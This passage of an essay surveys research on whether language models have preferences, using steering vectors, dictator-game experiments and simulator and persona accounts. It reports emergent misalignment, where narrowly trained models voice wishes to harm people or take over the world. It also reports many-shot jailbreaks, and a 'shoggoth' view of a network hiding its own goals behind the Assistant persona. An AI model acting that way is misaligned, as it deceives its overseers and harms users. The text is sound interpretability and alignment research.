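This rules out a vector that controls obedience in general, but the vector could still be a label attached to each option. If it means "this is the task the situation calls for", adding it to a harmless task would mislabel that task as required, and an obedient model would choose it. A vector that meant "I like this one" would have the same effect. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a preference among tasks from a judgement about which task is required.

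Prompts with conflicting instructions provide a more demanding test. One prompt tells the model that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt does not say how to weigh the two, so obedience alone does not determine the model's choice. Across such prompts, changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. This supports the preference interpretation, but people also weigh conflicting considerations when they decide what is appropriate, as when honesty conflicts with politeness.

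The researchers also moved the character's description to an earlier message to test whether steering depended on the description being next to the tasks. The range of the effect shrank only from 0.06–0.94 to 0.10–0.90. But a prompt can apply to a whole conversation, so a model that tracked what the prompt required would probably behave the same way.

They also argue that, because they trained the probe without a persona prompt, nothing in the procedure favoured a feature for obeying one. They grant that such a feature could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. Those preferences also seem likely to correlate with approval in general. The Assistant's lowest-ranked tasks included bribing employees to leak information and making false claims about herbal supplements, which most people disapprove of and developers train models to avoid. The vector also separated true statements from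 false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, and raters presumably approve of truth.

Characters trained into a network's weights avoid the problem of the persona prompt. The researchers took eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that others had trained to have traits such as sarcasm or remorse. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted each version's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did. But the approach failed for a cruel character that the researchers trained into Qwen, where the correlation was −0.10. The vector does not reliably track what a network has come to prefer, and the appendix leaves room for other explanations involving instruction-following.

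### What the base model already contains

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post from the same project, reports a probe that predicts the assistant's choices from the internal activity of the base version of Gemma. On topics left out of the fit, its predictions correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe of the assistant and 0.35 for one that used only a simple encoding of the task's text. The assistant probe's advantage over the base-model probe was largest on safety-related topics, mathematics and coding, which post-training emphasizes.

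Training on text alone therefore gives a network much of the information needed to predict what the assistant will choose. The post suggests two explanations. Pre-training may teach the network to represent what the current speaker values, or it may teach purely descriptive features that correlate with being valued. An animal could similarly represent "this leads to food" without that state being a desire for food. Post-training might then connect those descriptive features to choice.

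If the second explanation is right, training changes the role of information about what people like or approve of. The base model uses this information only to predict text, but in the assistant it becomes one of the causes of the model's behavior. An experimenter could test this by steering both models with the same vector. The vector should change which task the base model predicts a described speaker will choose, and in the assistant it should also change which task the model completes.

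The post's results were weaker than those of the later paper. Steering shifted the probability of a choice by only about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had no clear favourite. A probe trained on the Assistant also did not predict the choices of Damien Kross, with a correlation of −0.16, compared with 0.24 in the later paper. These differences suggest that the findings depend considerably on where in the network researchers look and how they fit the probe.

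### Internal features behind generous offers

Zhang and colleagues studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B produces its offers in the dictator game. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "generous" and "selfish", and compared its internal activity. Because that activity mixes many signals, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents it as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognizable ideas. The researchers kept the features that consistently distinguished generous from selfish prompts across nine pairs, then selected the 2,048 strongest, about 0.024 per cent of all the features.

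They then tested whether the features affect giving. They ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt, a method called activation patching. Replacing 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 that are more active in quick judgements reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size from the other selected features reduced it by 0.6.

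Next, they combined the differences in both groups of features into a steering vector and used it with a neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved offers towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in a trust game, where an investor sends money that triples on the way and the other player may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money, compared with 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted.

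Zhang and colleagues describe the behaviour as altruism, but some of the results look more like fairness. Adding the vector moved dictator offers towards half, where a fair player would stop, whereas a player who cared only about the stranger would give more. The vector also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as the second player in an ultimatum game. Someone who cared about the other player's gain would accept less, but a player who enforced a norm of fair division, or who disliked getting less than the other player, would demand more.

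A simpler explanation is that the vector makes "50" a more likely answer to questions about money. One of the features the researchers classed as fairness-related promotes the tokens "split" and "50". A push towards 50 would raise gifts, investments and minimum acceptable offers. As a control, the researchers steered the model while it solved three number puzzles, and its answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a choice about money with no correct answer.

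### Separating "good to me" from "what is approved"

Neither study varied what people approve of independently of the character the player was supposed to have. In an assistant, the two may be hard to separate because of how developers train it. An animal's pleasure carries information about what benefits the animal. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is information about what earned reward in post-training, and much of that reward measured raters' approval. The comparison is loose, since reward doesn't keep a network alive the way food keeps an animal alive. But training could easily have produced a single state that both registers approval and drives choice.

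Some evidence supports such merging. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found one direction in a smaller Qwen model that influences judgements of value, sentiment and truth. If approval used that direction too, the model might have no separate states for liking an option and for judging it acceptable.

An experiment could look for separate states by giving the model descriptions of towns with different customs. The model would first rate how appropriate the townspeople would find each possible act, as Krupka and Weber's raters did, and a probe trained on those ratings would provide an approval vector. In other conversations, the model would choose between the acts, and a probe trained on utilities inferred from those choices would provide a value vector. The experimenter would select acts so that approval and choice were uncorrelated in the training examples. If the model always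 chose what the town approved of, no such set of acts would exist and the experiment could not continue.

The next step is a dictator game in which the custom and the gift's effect vary independently. Custom would require handing over half the money in some towns and keeping all of it in others. The gift would reach the stranger in some games, and a bank would take all of it in the rest. The experimenter would state in the prompt that the custom is about handing the money over, whether or not it arrives. Finally, the experimenter would copy the approval vector's reading from a sharing town into a game in a keeping town, then repeat this while holding the value vector's readings for the possible offers at their original levels.

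The table shows what three kinds of player would do, assuming that they have at least some use for the money.

| What produces the offer | Custom changes to keeping | Bank takes the gift | Approval edited | Approval edited, value held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the stranger | Same offer | Lower offer | Same offer | Same offer |
| Preference for complying | Lower offer | Same offer | Higher offer | Same offer |
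| Norm acting without a preference | Lower offer | Same offer | Higher offer | Higher offer |

The last column distinguishes a preference for complying from a norm that motivates by itself, which besire theorists think is possible. If approval affects the offer only by changing how good each option seems, editing approval while holding the value readings fixed should not change the offer. If the offer still changes, approval affects it in some other way.

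That other route might also involve value, if the network stores value in more than one place. Removing Gilg and colleagues' vector hardly changed Gemma's choices, so holding one direction fixed might not hold the model's evaluation fixed. The experimenter would need to find and control a larger set of directions, and check that together they normally affect choice. Testing sums other than $100 would help show that a vector does more than promote the answer "50". So would a control in which the model divides money only between its own present and future.

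The experimenter should also repeat the edits while the model predicts what a townsperson will do. Changing the approval reading should change that prediction even if the model does not care about approval. A state that registered "good to me" should affect the model's own choice much more than its prediction of someone else's. If editing the value vector changed both equally, the vector would register what is good to whoever is choosing, whether the Assistant, Damien Kross or a stranger in the story.

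## Whose preference it would be: language models as distributions over characters

The same network produces the words of Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty, and those of the Assistant, who avoids it. We can say what each character prefers, but it is harder to say what the network prefers. Some researchers think a language model holds a probability distribution over possible speakers, rather than being a single speaker, and continues a text as they would. A preference for an even split could then belong to a character, to the network or to nobody.

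### A model trained on authors who disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe, and nothing in the article reveals the author's type.

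Andreas created 10,000 of these articles and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author and the rest only with an O-type author. A probe identified the author's type from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for A-type articles, the model produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

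The model as a whole believes neither set of statements, since its articles contradict one another. Andreas argues that in such a model, beliefs exist only for the individual authors it represents in a given context. The same reasoning applies to preferences. Andreas cites a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and setting its value made the generated reviews positive or negative. The unit represents liking and affects what the network writes, which is part of what functionalists require of a preference, but the liking it represents is the reviewer's.

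### Simulators and role-play

The pseudonymous writer janus developed a general version of this view in "Simulators", a September 2022 essay arguing that GPT models are simulators and the characters they produce are simulacra. The Astral Codex Ten post *janus simulators* explains that earlier writers had expected AI systems to be agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions, and janus argued that GPT models were none of these. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern generous people, misers and rocks without being generous or miserly themselves.

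Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, violet hour recalls that Habryka, an early commenter, called the essay's core thesis wrong. Another early commenter, Turner, said the essay exposed a large gap in earlier speculation but did not find it useful to describe language models as simulating.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and answers questions about it. A language model may pick nothing and just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the answers. (A model that first writes its choice in a hidden monologue can avoid this.) Shanahan and colleagues think the same happens with characters,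 with the model narrowing the range of possible characters as the conversation continues rather than choosing one at the start.

They conclude that the simulator has no preferences of its own, "not even simulated versions", although a character can appear to have them. The network has no true voice for users to uncover when they provoke a chatbot into making threats. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) contrasts this with human actors, who are still people whatever roles they play, whereas a language model lacks even the biological needs that all animals share.

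A similar test could show whether an offer of $50 reflects a settled motive. After the model makes the offer, the experimenter could tell it that the stranger would rather not take any money, then generate the next reply many times. If some replies repeat the offer and others withdraw it, the text up to that point did not determine whether the giver was generous or merely fair.

### The mixture formula

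The idea can be written as a formula:

*P*(choice | context) = Σ_c *P*(c | context) × *P*(choice | c, context).

The formula sums over characters *c*. The first factor is the probability that *c* is speaking, given the text so far, and the second is the probability that *c* makes the choice. *R²A* (2026) uses a continuous version of the formula and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It adds that the network need not have a separate part for each.

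*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A persona can behave differently in different situations as long as its values are consistent. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona.

Suppose there are only two kinds of character. Splitters share equally 90 per cent of the time, and keepers do so 10 per cent of the time. If the context makes it 70 per cent likely that the speaker is a splitter, the probability of an equal split is

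0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Now suppose the context also shows the speaker making a selfish choice in an earlier game. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker is a splitter falls to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21,

and the probability of an equal split in the next game falls to about 26 per cent. Nobody's preferences have changed. The earlier choice is evidence about who is speaking.

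Post-training might raise the initial share of splitters to 99 per cent. The probability of an equal split then starts at 89 per cent and falls only to 83 per cent after one selfish choice. The table compares both cases with a single player who shares equally 90 per cent of the time, regardless of earlier choices.

| Selfish choices in the context | 70% splitters | 99% splitters | Single player |
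|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 89% | 90% |
| One | 26% | 83% | 90% |
| Two | 12% | 54% | 90% |
| Three | 10% | 20% | 90% |

### How a norm can appear as a frequency

Suppose the splitters in the training text share because they follow a norm, while the keepers ignore it. A model that has learned the 70–30 mixture will share equally in 66 per cent of new conversations. That rate depends on how common norm-followers are in the text, and no character has a preference that would produce it.

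A researcher who fits utilities to the model's choices would still find a preference. In the Thurstone method that Mazeika and colleagues used, with the noise term set to one, choosing the equal split 66 per cent of the time implies that its utility is 0.41 higher than that of keeping everything. The gap would be 1.28 for a splitter and −1.28 for a keeper. The fitted utility therefore describes a mild preference for equality that neither kind of character has.

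Repeated games within one conversation can provide evidence of the mixture. A single player who independently splits 66 per cent of the time will split twice in a row in about 44 per cent of conversations. The mixture will do so in 57 per cent, because a speaker who splits once is probably a splitter. The test isn't conclusive, because a single player might also tend to repeat its earlier choice.

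The formula also complicates the earlier tests that change the norm while keeping the payoffs fixed. A prompt about a town that disapproves of sharing might make a norm-follower give less. But it might also suggest that the speaker is a different sort of person, which would lower the offer even if no character responded to the norm. To separate these effects, the experimenter could first describe the player in enough detail to leave little doubt about who is speaking, and then change the norm.

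A change of wording could have a similar effect. People who write "BTC" may differ from those who write "Bitcoin", so the abbreviation could have changed which character Gemini 2.0 Flash was simulating. This would make its offers less arbitrary than they looked. It does not explain, however, why people who write "BTC" would be more generous.

### When one character dominates

GPT-4o's hundred identical offers could come from a stable agent or from a distribution in which nearly every likely character splits equally. When 99 per cent of the probability belongs to characters who split equally, the model behaves much like one fairly reliable person, and for most practical purposes an observer could treat it as a stable agent.

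The difference appears when the context contains a lot of contrary evidence. In the table, three selfish choices reduce the probability of an equal split from 89 to 20 per cent. Anthropic explains some successful attacks on chatbots the same way. If a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, the examples become overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. A generous woman who found three selfish decisions forged in her diary would not become selfish, because she would have other evidence of what she is like and could refuse to accept the entries as hers.

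Some evidence suggests that the Assistant has a special place among a model's characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write short summaries in the voice of 22 characters, from a librarian to a pirate. The model then read the summaries, as the Assistant or as one of the characters, and reported whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 89 per cent to having written the librarian's summaries and 5 per cent to having written the pirate's.

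When the model judged as a character far from the Assistant, such as a dragon, its answers were partly predictable from how much less uncertain the network was about the text when playing that character than when playing the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant in this comparison, and none worked as well across these distinctive characters. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that other characters are departures from a default. If so, the Assistant's preferences might also persist to some extent when the model plays someone else.

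Some experiments with assigned characters fit this suggestion. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a program that tried to identify which of 43 characters had written each post in a simulated online community. It was right 32.6 per cent of the time, against 2.3 per cent by chance, so the models gave the characters different voices. But in Cook and colleagues' dictator games, assigned characters had little effect on most models' offers.

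The two experiments used different characters and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. One explanation is that the Assistant's habits with money remain when its voice changes. Another is that the models represent nearly all ordinary people as sharing equally, so changing the character would make little difference. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the model characters who are known for meanness but whose descriptions do not mention money.

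### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out Anthropic's persona selection model, which applies these ideas to assistants. On this account, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each post-training example then provides evidence about which version is correct, raising the probability of characters who would give that answer and lowering the probability of those who would not. To predict what a chatbot will do, we should therefore ask what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah credit Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others with the underlying ideas.

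They do not claim that this explains everything a chatbot does. They also accept that some uncertainty about the Assistant remains after training, so the context can still affect which version of it appears.

Their most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour behaves badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites later work showing that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar internal representations of misaligned behaviour. On the persona account, the network infers what kind of character would insert security flaws into someone's code, and a malicious character is one possibility.

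Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the Assistant being malicious, 19 per cent to it being careless and 80 per cent to it being competent. In reply to an ordinary request, a malicious Assistant writes insecure code 80 per cent of the time, a careless one 40 per cent and a competent one 2 per cent. After one insecure answer, the probabilities become 8 per cent for malicious, 76 per cent for careless and 16 per cent for competent. The malicious character is now eight times as likely as before, which will also affect answers that have nothing to do with code.

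The best evidence for this explanation is that training on the same code does not make the model broadly misaligned when users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful character would also write insecure code on request, so the answer no longer suggests malice.

The same method could show what a model learns from training on equal splits. One copy could be trained to give half in games whose rules require it, and another to give half when nothing requires it. On the persona account, the first copy should become more obedient, while the second should become kinder or fairer in other situations too. Tests such as the essay contest could show whether the second copy had learned a concern for the stranger or only a norm of sharing.

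### Objections to the evidence

In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that the persona account could just as easily have explained the opposite result, in which the models remained well-meaning, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers. One of the authors replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file for no apparent reason. The author added that the account predicts only more malice than before training, not that most answers will be malicious.

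In the example above, both of them have a point, because malice became eight times as likely but remained much less likely than carelessness. The reader conceded that another result is harder to explain away. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance giving the number of US states as 38. The reader still wanted, reasonably, the account to make surprising predictions in advance.

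The arithmetic also overestimates malice if we take it literally. Each further example of insecure code doubles the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than careless, so after ten examples malice would be almost certain. But the trained models give malicious answers only some of the time. Anthropic therefore considers it somewhat too strong to strictly equate training with this kind of updating.

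Another difficulty is that training may damage the characters as well as select among them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when they answered questionnaires in character, and that their answers varied more when they answered the same question again as the same character. In one large model, the internal representations of different characters also varied along fewer dimensions. Selection alone would change only the first factor in the mixture formula, but these results suggest that harmful training also changes the second, by making the network worse at representing what each character would do.

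There is better evidence that assistants reuse what they learned in pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotional content as accurately in base models as in the assistants built from them. The preference vector also predicts the choices of several characters, as one would expect if the network used the same machinery for whoever is speaking. But we cannot tell from shared machinery whether anything in the network other than the characters has preferences.

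### Where the agency would be

Anthropic describes three main views of where a chatbot's agency might lie. On the operating-system view, the network is like a computer running a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network is an agent with its own goals and wears the Assistant character as a mask. On the router view, which falls between these, a simple mechanism in the network selects the characters and in doing so may pursue a goal that none of them has.

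The post's example of a router is a network trained to keep users engaged. It could learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch personalities, even though none of the personalities wants to hold the user's attention. Similarly, a network trained to satisfy evaluators might select a kind character in one dictator game and a strict rule-follower in another, so that every offer would be $50 but no single motive would explain them all.

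| View | What the network has | What the character has |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | No norms or preferences | Possibly both |
| Router | At most a simple goal from training | Possibly both, but the character may change |
| Shoggoth | Its own preferences, perhaps very unlike ours | Norms and preferences that are only an act |

On the operating-system view, we can therefore ask whether the Assistant gave $50 out of fairness or kindness, but the question makes no sense for the network. On the shoggoth view, knowing why the Assistant gave $50 would tell us little about the network, which might be offering the money for some other purpose.

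One could object that on the operating-system view nobody prefers anything, because a simulated character's preferences are not real. Shanahan and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that a chatbot does not act for itself, but that the distinction between acting for oneself and role-playing it begins to look moot once the role-play has real effects, for example through email. If the Assistant controls a bank account, the stranger receives the same $50 either way. The distinction still matters for predicting later behavior, because a network with its own goals might stop playing the Assistant.

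*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* criticizes Anthropic's list of views for reading a little like free association. The criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic's post does not choose among the views and much of the same evidence fits each of them. Other critics think that further training could make the list obsolete. In the discussion of the post, one reader predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would break down the distinction between the Assistant and the network. What remained would be descended from the Assistant but would no longer resemble any character in the training text, and the Assistant's preferences would be the network's preferences. The post's authors thought this possible, but had not found their account less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

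### The coin-flip experiment

If the network only simulates characters, the Assistant's preferences should affect only the text that the Assistant writes. Anthropic tested this with an unfinished message from a user. In one version, the user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model should do. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program that calculates how much of a toxic chemical to release into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The user announces the flip, and the text stops just before the result.

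In earlier tests, the dice problem was among the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose most often, and the poisoning program was among those it chose least. The network continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The researchers built 50 prompts by pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and writing two versions of each pair, with heads assigned to a different task in each, so a general tendency to write "heads" could not explain the findings. Across these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

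The base model's answer is the better prediction, since a fair coin is no more likely to select a harmless task than a harmful one. Post-training therefore changed more than how the Assistant speaks in its own turns. But most text outside those turns still looks like base model output. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, on which the network would pursue its own goals in any kind of text.

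Each view can explain the coin-flip result. On the shoggoth view, the network has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the network's other characters, including the user. Anthropic also suggests that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events generally go the way the Assistant would like.

A simpler possibility is that the network learned to expect harmless transcripts. In the published example, the preferred task is harmless and the other would help a mass murderer, so the result can't show whether the network favours what the Assistant prefers or just avoids harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also avoids some harmful text outside conversations. When the researchers gave it the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject.

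Pairs of harmless tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that it finds tedious, would help to separate these explanations. An expectation of harmless transcripts gives no reason to favour either result, but a preference that had spread through the network would still favour the task the Assistant likes. The experimenter could also change who will do the task, by making clear in the prompt that it will be Damien Kross. Leakage from whichever character is present should then favour the cruel task. An expectation of harmless transcripts should still favour the harmless one, but so should a network that had taken on the Assistant's own preferences, so this second test can't replace the first.

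None of these tests would easily distinguish a network that wants what the Assistant wants from one in which the Assistant's traits affect every character. To tell them apart, researchers would need a case in which the network gave up something the Assistant wants in order to get something else.

An experimenter could adapt the coin flip to the $50. The user would write that a stranger receives $50 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, then announce the flip. If the network favoured heads, a norm of sharing would be a poor explanation, because such a norm applies to how people divide money, not to how a coin lands. A habit of predicting happy endings would still be a good explanation, and the experimenter could check for it with a version in which heads means that it will be sunny tomorrow.
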